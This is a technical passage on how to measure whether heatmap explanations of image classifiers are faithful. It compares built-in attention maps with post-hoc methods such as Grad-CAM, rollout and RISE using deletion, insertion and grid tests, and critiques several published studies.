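B − A is the effect of changing the network on the Grad-CAM score, and C − B is the effect of changing the explainer while keeping the network the same. They add up to C − A, the only difference that the usual comparison measures. There is no fourth cell because a plain network has no attention map.

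The numbers below are invented, for a faithfulness score on which higher is better:

| Invented study | A | B | C | Network (B − A) | Explainer (C − B) | Usual comparison (C − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

In the usual comparison, the attention map scores 0.10 higher in both studies. But for someone who already has the attention network, Grad-CAM is the better explanation to show in the first study, and the attention map is better in the second. The difference C − A is still useful for choosing between two complete systems, but it doesn't explain why one scored better.

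The middle cell, B, can sometimes be derived algebraically. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each image into patches, removed one patch at a time, and correlated the drop in the class score with the heatmap's total in that patch. BagNet's own map reached a rank correlation of 0.80, while the best general-purpose post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.25. As with Soft-CAM on a ResNet, CAM on BagNet gives the built-in map up to a constant. Cell B therefore equals cell C if the post-hoc method is CAM, and BagNet's advantage over CAM on ResNet-50 comes entirely from the network. BagNet's small receptive fields are a likely cause, because they keep most of a patch's effect close to that patch.

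The value of B − A may depend on the post-hoc method. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) tested two explainers on networks trained with and without an extra loss that pushes the average feature map towards the marked defect. The loss improved localisation by the average feature map on three of four networks, but significantly improved localisation by Grad-CAM on only one, ResNet-50. Cells A and B therefore need at least two post-hoc methods.

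B − A also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, since a module adds parameters too. *Compact Quantum Channel Attention for Static ASL Recognition* (2026) controls for this by comparing its module with an ordinary small network with a matching number of parameters. For a spatial module, a similar control is to train the network with every attention map replaced by its own average. An Attention Branch Network also has a second training loss, so its control should keep the branch and the loss but leave out the multiplication.

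### How training alone changes a post-hoc map

The network effect can be large even when the architecture stays almost the same. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNets trained with three losses, with Grad-CAM computed at the same layer each time. One is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The other two are contrastive losses, which pull the features of same-class images together and push others apart, and a linear classifier is then fitted to the finished features. The deletion score below is again the area under the output curve as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better. All figures are averages over five seeds.

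| Training loss | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: deletion score | ImageNet-S50: accuracy | ImageNet-S50: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.3% | 0.37 | 89.2% | 0.17 |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.8% | 0.27 | 85.9% | 0.10 |
| Triplet (contrastive) | 94.7% | 0.32 | 82.6% | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracies differ by at most 0.7 points, and the 0.10 gap between the first two deletion scores is about ten times the standard deviation across seeds. However, the contrastive networks also trained for longer on CIFAR-10, and the supervised contrastive ones were trained on more heavily altered images, so the loss may not be the only cause of the gap. Arrighi and colleagues add that the cross-entropy maps are not necessarily less faithful, because contrastive networks may handle images with missing pixels better, which would make the test more reliable for them.

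In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) changed much less. They froze the whole network except its final classifier, which they trained with either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They then made mosaics of images from different classes and measured how much of a heatmap's positive evidence for a class fell on that class's image. For a ResNet-50 pre-trained with DINO, which uses no labels, switching from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy raised the score of LRP maps from 52% to 92%. With three other pre-training methods, the gains were between 18 and 32 points.

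They explain this by a property of the softmax that also affects evidence maps. Adding one fixed vector to every class's weights changes the heatmaps but not the predictions. Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers that differ only in this way, and their LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%. With binary cross-entropy, adding such a vector would change the predictions too. For an existing softmax classifier with a linear last layer, one can subtract the average of all the classes' weight vectors from each of them. Two classifiers that differ only by a fixed vector then give identical maps.

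Changing the classifier also affects built-in explanations. The scores of B-cos networks' built-in maps rose from 43% to 80% with DINO features. But Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks, so these results don't show how much a new classifier would change Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet.

Architecture also affects the patch correlations. Using the same explainers, Hesse and colleagues found that the correlations fell as ResNets got deeper, from 18 to 152 layers, and mostly fell as the networks got wider. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales the features between layers, raised the correlation for every explainer they examined.

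Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, added squeeze-and-excitation, spatial attention or CBAM to a ResNet-18 and found that the results of its logistic regression probes hardly changed. A probe is a simple classifier fitted to one layer's features to show how much of the task the network has solved by that depth. The paper abbreviates these probes as "LRP", which also stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, so this older result can be mistaken for evidence on the other side. It suggests that attention modules don't change how much of the task each layer solves, but it has no bearing on which parts of the image a heatmap marks.

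### Matching accuracy

A more accurate network may rely on different parts of the image, so cells A and B should have similar accuracy. How closely they match without adjustment depends on the network. In 2018, Woo and colleagues reported that CBAM cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet from 24.56% to 22.66%, but ResNet-18's only from 29.60% to 29.27%. Fukui and colleagues' attention branch cut a ResNet's error from 22.19% to 21.37% on ImageNet and from 24.14% to 22.82% on CIFAR-100. Part of that improvement may come from the branch's extra loss term.

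Recent results still vary. Ullah, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Integration of Attention Modules into CNNs*, report gains for all five networks they tried on two medical datasets. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, ran a more closely matched test on CIFAR-100, with the same data split and the same initial weights for the shared layers:

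| Network | Accuracy without attention | Accuracy with CBAM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.88% | 76.19% | −0.69 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.19% | 68.34% | +0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.96% | 77.82% | +1.86 |
| ResNet-56 | 70.54% | 71.81% | +1.27 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.04% | 71.26% | +1.22 |

With an agreed margin of one percentage point, only the first two pairs would qualify. The margin should be set before anyone sees the heatmaps, and the test set has to be large enough to check it. On 500 images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to show that two networks are within one point of each other unless they make nearly the same mistakes.

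If the performance gap between two networks exceeds the margin, the best remedy is to give both the same search over training settings, as Gomez and colleagues did. Stopping the better network early also closes the gap, but it produces a network nobody would use.

Overall accuracy can hide a difference on a rare class. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* found in five-fold cross-validation on bridge images that adding CBAM to a ResNet-18 significantly improved its recall, the share of cracks it detected (p = 0.0076). When most images show no crack, two networks could meet the accuracy margin even if one misses many more cracks, so the margin should apply to each class.

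Each arm also needs several training runs, because the random seed and the sample of data can by themselves change how methods rank, as Bouthillier and others have shown. The number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary. Starting both networks in a pair from the same initial weights, as Puhan and Priya did, removes one source of variation.

Finally, both networks should be tested on the same images. Two networks that are each 80% accurate may both be right on as few as 60% of the images, so averaging each network's results over its own correct answers could compare them on different images. Using only the images that both classify correctly solves this but favours easy images. A stricter filter makes that problem worse. Hesse and colleagues warn that the 250 most confidently classified images, which one earlier evaluation used, may not be representative. Repeating the analysis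 on all images where the networks agree, right or wrong, shows whether the filter affects the result.

### Correcting for confidence

Two equally accurate networks can differ in confidence, and this alone changes their deletion scores. Suppose one network starts at a probability of 0.95 and the other at 0.75. Both receive the same pixel ranking, both end at 0.05 when every pixel is gone, and both lose the same fraction of their confidence at each step. The numbers are invented:

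| Pixels removed | First network | Second network | Normalised, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| One third | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Deletion score (area) | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The second network's heatmap appears more faithful only because that network started out less confident. An insertion score, which rises as pixels are restored and where higher is better, would instead favor the more confident network.

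The last column uses a normalisation from *Restricting the Flow* (2020):

$$s = \frac{p-b}{t_1-b},$$

where $p$ is the probability at some step, $t_1$ is the network's average top probability on the original images and $b$ is its average output on fully degraded ones. Both averages should come from the images used in the comparison. Averages are safer than separate values for each image, since $t_1-b$ can be close to zero for a single image.

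Gomez and colleagues instead divided each curve by its highest value, which leaves the floor $b$ in place. The floor matters most with two classes, where a blank image may still get a probability of 0.5. If the two networks' probabilities fall from 0.95 and 0.75 to 0.5, with the same normalised curve as before, their raw scores are 0.68 and 0.60. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.72 and 0.80, which reverses the order, while the formula gives 0.40 for both.

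The formula fixes the two ends of the curve but not its shape, which still depends on the network's confidence. Suppose a two-class network's score difference falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0 as pixels are removed. Its normalised probability at the middle step is 0.70. Halving all its scores would make the network less confident without changing any of its answers, but the middle value would drop to 0.56. Applying the formula to the score difference instead gives 0.5 in both cases. The patch correlation of Hesse and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it compares only the order of the drops in score. It requires fine-tuning each network on images with a missing patch, which left accuracy almost unchanged for most of the networks they tested.

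### Matching the resolution, class, layer and fill

The heatmaps should have the same resolution. In the embryo study, the plain network's maps had 14 by 14 cells, while one attention network's had 56 by 56. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse grid probably explains at least some of the blur in the post-hoc maps. Averaging the finer maps down to the coarser grid before scoring removes the advantage of the finer grid. Scores at the original resolution are also worth reporting, because fine detail may be a real benefit of the attention network's design.

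All class-specific maps should explain the same class. On images that both networks classify correctly, this is the true class. CBAM's attention map has no class index, so no class has to be chosen for it. For gradient methods, the class score before the softmax is a better starting point than the probability after it. Hesse and colleagues found that starting from the probability lowered the patch correlation of almost every method.

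The layer matters because Grad-CAM does much worse at early layers than at the last one, according to work by Rao and others that Gairola and colleagues cite. An attention map from an early block and a Grad-CAM map from the last block would therefore differ in depth as well as method. Puhan and Priya's results suggest why gradients are less useful early on. They put a single CBAM module in one of the four stages of a ResNet-18 and used the gradient to predict how bypassing the module would change the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was −0.04 at the first stage, 0.68 at the second, 0.77 at the third and 1.00 at the last. For cells B and C, the fairest choice is to put the module at the end of the last stage and compute Grad-CAM at its output.

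Deletion tests must also replace the removed pixels in the same way for every method compared. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 explainers on one ResNet-50 by deletion score, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether the removed pixels were replaced with noise, a single colour, a local average or an image with part of its frequency spectrum removed.

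### Null maps

A score means little without the scores of maps that contain no information about the network. *Restricting the Flow* included a random map in two tests. The degradation score is the area between two curves, one from removing the lowest-ranked tiles first and the other from removing the highest-ranked first. The box score is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the box around the object, counting as many pixels as the box contains. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

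| Map | Degradation score (8 × 8 tiles) | Box score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Plain gradient | 0.002 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.465 |

The plain gradient is no better than chance on the first test but appears to do fairly well on the second. The random map scores 0.167 on the second test because the boxes cover about a sixth of the image on average. That is too weak a baseline for photographs, in which the object is usually near the middle. A fixed bright blob at the centre would probably score higher without using the image, so a comparison of localisation should include one.

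An edge detector is the third useful null map. Arrighi and colleagues cite evidence that explainers working directly on pixels respond strongly to edges, regardless of their meaning. Edges often coincide with objects, so an edge map can look convincing and score well. An explainer that does no better than the edge detector has not been shown to reveal anything about the network.

All three null maps should be scored on both networks, because one network may lose confidence faster than the other whatever is removed. In another invented example, Grad-CAM's normalised deletion score improves from 0.40 on the plain network to 0.35 on the attention network, but a random map's score also improves, from 0.60 to 0.50. Grad-CAM's advantage over the random map is therefore smaller on the attention network, at 0.15 compared with 0.20.

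## Measuring faithfulness by removing and restoring pixels

A faithful heatmap is brightest at the pixels the network depends on most. Hiding those pixels should lower the class probability quickly, and showing only them should raise it quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores to measure these two effects, and the scores are now among the most common measures of faithfulness.

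### Two areas under a curve

Both tests rank the pixels from brightest to darkest on the heatmap. The deletion test replaces them in that order, in $n$ equal steps, with a fill such as black. Let $p_k$ be the probability, after step $k$, of the class that the network predicted for the intact image. The insertion test starts from an image made only of fill and restores the original pixels in the same order, which gives probabilities $q_k$. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

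$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{q_{k-1}+q_k}{2}.$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Here is an invented example with four steps:

| Pixels removed or restored | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

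The deletion score is (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10)/4 = 0.30, and the insertion score is (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.90)/4 = 0.60.

Deletion tests whether the network needs the pixels that the heatmap highlights, and insertion tests whether those pixels are enough. In a photograph of two dogs, a heatmap that highlights only one of them can score well on insertion and badly on deletion, because the second dog is still visible after the first is removed.

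If the deletion and insertion tests use the same fill, reversing the heatmap's ranking swaps their scores, because hiding the lowest-ranked pixels first produces the same images as the insertion test, in the opposite order. A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, so random rankings must have the same average score on both tests. If the averages clearly differ, the code probably has a fault.

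Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that both scores use only the order of the pixels. Squaring every value in a positive heatmap would make all but its brightest spots fade without changing either score.

The heatmap's resolution affects deletion and insertion scores in opposite directions. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. A sharp map helps deletion because the crucial pixels are removed first, while a more diffuse map helps insertion because useful surroundings are also restored. Differences in grid size may therefore partly explain why, in the embryo study by Gomez and colleagues, attention maps did better when pixels were hidden and post-hoc maps did better when pixels were revealed.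 *EvalAttAI* (2023) also found that the explainers with the best deletion scores could have the worst insertion scores.

Scores from different networks are hard to compare because the networks differ in confidence. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) found a correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score. Networks trained to resist malicious changes to the image all scored better than ordinary ones on deletion and worse on insertion, regardless of the quality of their heatmaps. Raw scores from different networks therefore need the normalisation described earlier.

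### What to put in place of a removed pixel

Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They argue that blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, because it can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion, a constant background creates false evidence, because an oval region restored on it may look like a balloon.

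The choice of fill can change which pixel counts as more important, even in a model with only two pixels. Suppose the class score is $2x_1 + 4x_2$, with pixel brightnesses $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. Replacing the first pixel with black (0) lowers the score by 1.8, while replacing the second lowers it by 2.0, so the second matters more. With mid-grey (0.5), the drops are 0.8 and 0, so the first matters more. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different changes to the image.

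*Back to the Baseline* extends this argument to all linear models. With a black fill, the best ranking comes from multiplying each pixel by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all produce that ranking. If the fill instead adds random noise to the pixel, the average effect depends only on the weights, and the paper gives the plain gradient as the best map. A fill can thus favour explainers that use the same kind of replacement.

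A more general objection is that a half-blackened photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the evidence has gone or because the network handles strange images badly. *Back to the Baseline* measured how strange the images were by comparing their features inside the network with those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Insertion ranked the explainers more consistently across 11 fills, but the paper attributes this to insertion always starting from an abnormal-looking image, so that the explainers that do best are those that most quickly make the image look normal again.

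None of the existing fills solved the problem. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and the network often made a confident prediction for an image containing only fill. Using a generative model to paint in a realistic background fails because the model can put back the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, for example, the generative model replaces the snow with more snow.

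The paper's own fill is an image optimised so that the features entering the network's last layer are zero. It removes more information for the same degree of strangeness. Because each network needs its own version, a comparison of two networks partly reflects the difference between their fills, though explainers can still be compared on a single network.

### The wafer-map study

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li used deletion and insertion to compare attention-based and gradient-based heatmaps. Their images were 64-by-64-pixel wafer maps, which show the working and faulty chips on a round silicon disc. The networks sorted the maps into eight fault patterns, such as a ring around the edge, and a ninth class for no pattern.

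They trained four networks from scratch, with three random seeds each:

- ResNet-18 with a CBAM module after each of its four stages.
- DenseNet121, a convolutional network without attention, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.
- ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer. It cuts the image into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and represents each by a vector called a token. In each of 12 layers, every token collects information from all the others in proportion to attention weights. An extra class token collects information in the same way, and the classifier uses only that token.
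- Swin-Tiny, a transformer that limits attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches as it goes, so that it ends with a spatial grid like that of a convolutional network.

Grad-CAM explained the first, second and fourth of these networks. For ViT-Tiny, they used attention rollout, which estimates how much information reaches the class token from each patch. It averages each layer's attention weights into a matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to every token. It then mixes that matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for the skip connection, and multiplies the results through the layers:

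$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \hat A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I.$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of the last $R$. Suppose there are two patches and two layers. In the first layer, patch 1 gives all its attention to patch 2, while patch 2 and the class token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives all its attention to patch 1. The last layer's attention alone would mark only patch 1. But half of what patch 1 holds after the first layer came from patch 2, so rollout gives each patch 0.25 and leaves 0.5 with the class token.

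Rollout has the weaknesses of other attention maps, such as the lack of a class index. It also multiplies the attention matrices together, which the network itself never does, so it is a post-hoc summary of built-in weights, although Jia and colleagues call it a "native readout". They hypothesize that a heatmap is more faithful the closer its calculation is to the network's own decision process.

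They set removed pixels to zero, the value of the background around the wafer. They tested 198 images per training run, or 594 per network. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the nine per-class accuracies.

| Network and explainer | Balanced accuracy | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |
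| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |

Rollout on ViT-Tiny did far better than the others on both scores, and the deletion ranking was the same for each seed. ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy does not seem to be the cause, because its lead remained on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly in one set of runs. The next table gives the deletion scores of three controls, each with one training run per network. Its second column repeats the main test for those runs.

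| Network | Own explainer, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Own explainer, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order. So the main result compares a working heatmap with maps that contain almost no information. (The random order's insertion scores were between 0.453 and 0.494, close to its deletion scores, as the symmetry requires.)

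RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks. The convolutional networks do depend on a small set of pixels, and a post-hoc method can find them. On ViT-Tiny, RISE scored less than half as much as rollout on the same trained network. This is the study's most direct comparison of an attention-based heatmap with a working post-hoc one, and the post-hoc heatmap was better. However, RISE had an advantage because, like the test, it sets pixels to zero and records the probability.

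### How coarse the Grad-CAM maps were

The small size of the final grid could explain why Grad-CAM failed. Jia and colleagues report a grid of 2 by 2 cells for Swin-Tiny, but do not report the size for the convolutional networks. It was very likely also 2 by 2, because the standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet121 shrink each side of an image by a factor of 32, from 64 pixels to 2 cells. The paper's parameter counts match those of the standard versions exactly, apart from the CBAM modules and the adjustments for single-channel images and nine classes. However, the networks could still have used a different stride, which would change the grid size without changing the parameter count.

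A heatmap made from a 2 by 2 grid contains only four numbers. If the software stretches it by the usual bilinear interpolation, the brightest area is always towards a corner, even when the fault is a cluster at the centre of the wafer. Because the wafer is round, some of the pixels near the corners are background and already have the value zero, so removing them changes nothing.

The published heatmaps fit this explanation. Grad-CAM on the ResNet placed nearly the same blob at the upper left for all nine classes. Across all 594 images, the rank correlation between the heatmap and the faulty chips was 0.04 for the ResNet, 0.02 for DenseNet121 and 0.04 for Swin-Tiny, compared with 0.32 for rollout, which uses a 16-by-16 grid.

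Jia and colleagues argue that resolution isn't the main reason, because Grad-CAM also failed on ViT-Tiny, with a deletion score of 0.492. However, they computed Grad-CAM at the last transformer layer. After that layer, only the class token affects the prediction, so the gradient at every patch is zero and the Grad-CAM map should be blank, as it is in the paper's figure for ViT-Tiny. A blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily, which would explain why the score is so close to the 0.480 for a random order. Computing Grad-CAM at the input to the last layer's attention would be a more informative test, because the patches still affect the class token there.

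This also weakens the paper's estimate of why rollout did well. On ViT-Tiny, a map made from only the last layer's attention to the patches had a deletion score of 0.367, between the scores for rollout and Grad-CAM. From these scores, Jia and colleagues attribute about 42% of rollout's advantage to reading the attention weights directly and 52% to combining all the layers. The estimate for combining layers compares two working maps, but the estimate for reading the weights directly depends on the blank Grad-CAM map.

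### Blur fill and the second dataset

When Jia and colleagues replaced removed pixels with a blurred copy of the image, Grad-CAM on the ResNet overtook rollout with the best deletion score, 0.559, and ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny had the worst scores. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring partly rebuilds a small cluster of faults from its neighbours, which worsens the score of a heatmap that marks the cluster precisely. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur in deletion tests for a similar reason. Replacing pixels with zero also makes more sense on a wafer map, where zero means "no chip here". But the blur test had no random order for comparison, so we can't tell whether a score of 0.693 is worse than chance or whether all the heatmaps did poorly.

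The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of products and materials, with outlines of any defects. The networks only had to tell good items from defective ones. They started from weights trained on ImageNet and used larger images (256 by 256 pixels). Jia and colleagues tested one training run per network on 200 images with defects. Overlap is the area shared by the heatmap and the defect, divided by the area that either covers.

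| Network and explainer | Deletion score | RISE deletion score | Overlap with defect | RISE overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

Rollout now had the worst deletion score of the networks' own explainers but the best overlap with the defects, so it did localise well while scoring poorly on faithfulness. The overlap figures are low partly because the calculation counted the brighter half of every heatmap as marked. Under that rule, a heatmap can score at most 0.2 on a defect that fills a tenth of the image, and a heatmap unrelated to the defect would score about 0.09.

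Grad-CAM's recovery is consistent with the explanation based on grid size. A network that shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32 has an 8 by 8 grid here, or 64 numbers instead of four. The recovery doesn't confirm that explanation, though, because too much else changed between the datasets, including the pre-training, the number of classes and the kind of image.

RISE, the best method on wafers, had very poor deletion scores on three of the four networks. Finer masks did not consistently help, and one finer setting gave a deletion score of 0.989 on ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained networks differ too much internally for RISE to give similar results on all of them. A simpler explanation may be that covering parts of a product makes it look damaged, so the network classifies nearly every masked image as defective. RISE would then have almost no differences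 in probability from which to build a heatmap.

Jia and colleagues did not test whether a built-in attention map in a convolutional network is more faithful than Grad-CAM. They showed the maps from the four CBAM modules for a single wafer but never scored them, and they had no plain ResNet-18 for comparison. Of the three model-explainer pairs described earlier, they measured only cell B, Grad-CAM on the attention network. Their evidence for attention comes entirely from a transformer, whose heatmap differs from the others in network, method and resolution.

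### Training an explainer on the curves

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained an explainer to get good insertion and deletion scores. Their method, Ra-NEM, is post-hoc because it leaves the classifier frozen. It adds a small second network that uses the classifier's features to rank every pixel. Each training step keeps the top $k$ pixels, for a random $k$, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. Training rewards rankings that keep the probability of the original prediction high.

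They measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM++ is the refinement of Grad-CAM mentioned earlier.

| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

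Ra-NEM was the best of nine explainers on three networks but came fifth on VGG16. Its success shows that the usual heatmaps are well short of the highest possible score, at least on ConvNeXt. It also makes the score less useful as evidence of faithfulness, because the training rewards any ranking that finds pixels that keep the probability high in a half-blurred image, whether or not it reflects how the classifier handles the intact photograph.

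Møller and colleagues defend the curves as a training target by pointing to the three fills, the random $k$ and several further checks. In one check, they randomised the classifier's weights, and the new pixel rankings barely correlated with the old ones (0.051 on average). This rules out an explainer that ignores the classifier and outlines objects. But Ra-NEM receives only the classifier's features, so scrambling those features would disrupt its heatmaps whether or not they were faithful. In another check, they measured what share of pixels they had to remove before the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, the share was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. That test also sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, so it is close to what Ra-NEM trained on.

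They also report that the order of the explainers stays stable when the fill changes. Their figures for ConvNeXt support this only in part:

| Explainer | Zero for deletion, blur for insertion | Noise for both | Zero for both | Blur for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.253 | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.332 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.468 | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

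Ra-NEM ranks first in every column. But Integrated Gradients ranks above RISE with the usual mixture of fills and below it when any one fill is used alone.

A single heatmap also cannot always rank patches so that the top-ranked ones form the best set of every size. Suppose patch A alone gives a probability of 0.5, and B or C alone gives 0.3. Together, B and C give 0.9, while A with either of them gives 0.6. The best single patch is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best at both steps. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area finds the best set of every size if each best set contains the smaller ones, but they concede that this condition is unrealistic for many networks.

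The main concern in comparing post-hoc methods with built-in attention is that some explainers resemble the test more closely than others. Ra-NEM trains on partly filled images, and RISE builds its heatmap from them, whereas built-in attention is normally trained on intact images. If a post-hoc method scores higher, part of its lead may therefore come from this similarity to the test.

### A built-in map and post-hoc maps on the same predictions

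Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, compared a built-in map with post-hoc ones without changing the network. The network is a small transformer with no class token. It divides an image into 196 patches and computes evidence for each class $c$ at each patch $i$ after both of its transformer layers. The class score is a weighted average of that evidence:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\Big(\tfrac14\,e^{(1)}_{i,c} + \tfrac34\,e^{(2)}_{i,c}\Big).$$

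Angelakis trained it on seven sets of medical images, including blood cells, chest X-rays and retinal scans, with 50 images per class and ten random seeds. For each dataset and seed, all training methods used the same images, and all versions of the new network started from the same weights. The explainers then explained the same 1,200 predictions by the same trained networks. This measures the effect of the explainer alone (C − B in the earlier scheme, with several post-hoc methods in cell B).

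| Explainer | Deletion score | Insertion score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.339 | 0.364 | 9.9 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.364 | 21.1 ms |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 | 623.4 ms |
| Attention rollout | 0.302 | 0.384 | 11.3 ms |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 0.279 | 0.423 | 22.4 ms |
| RISE | 0.356 | 0.385 | 45.6 ms |
| Random order | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.4 ms |

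The built-in map scored almost the same as Grad-CAM. It was slightly better than a random pixel order on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. Rollout with gradients was clearly better on both, although it is post-hoc. RISE did poorly, but it used only 128 masks, compared with 4,000 in the wafer-map study.

The scores probably fall in a narrow range because the networks were weak after so little training. On the retinal scans, for example, their average F1 was only 0.27. Angelakis ran paired significance tests between training methods but gives only averages for the explainers, so small differences in the table, such as the one between the built-in map and Grad-CAM, mean little.

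The evidence adds up exactly to the class score but, as with Soft-CAM, not at the level of pixels. This may partly explain the built-in map's poor result, because attention mixes information between patches before the network computes the evidence.

The heatmap also differs from the evidence. Angelakis applies a softmax to the evidence at each depth before combining the two maps. This preserves the order of the patches at each depth but can change it in the combined map, although Angelakis writes that the order is preserved. For example, one patch could have evidence of 6 at the first depth and 0 at the second, and another could have 0 and 1.5. If the depths have weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the first patch adds more to the class score, 1.5 against 1.125, but the combined map gives it 0.39 and the second patch 0.61. Scoring the raw weighted evidence instead would show how much of the poor result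 comes from the softmax.

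## Measuring faithfulness where the right answer is known

In a deletion test, the network's output may change because blacking out pixels makes the image unnatural, rather than because evidence was removed. Other tests avoid this problem by fixing in advance which parts of the input the network can use. The experimenter then knows some regions that a faithful heatmap must not highlight, and can check them without blacking out pixels.

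### Several photographs in one grid

The grid test joins photographs of different classes, usually four or nine, into one large image and asks an explainer for a heatmap of each class in turn. The score for class $i$ is the share of the heatmap's positive values that falls on the photograph of that class. In a grid of $n$ by $n$ photographs, let $H_j$ be the sum of the positive values on photograph $j$. The score is then

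$$\text{score}_i = \frac{H_i}{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_{n^2}}.$$

In an $n$ by $n$ grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores $1/n^2$. The grid test uses an ordinary classifier trained on single photographs, whereas Pandey and colleagues trained new networks on their mosaics. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) uses 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so each photograph should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

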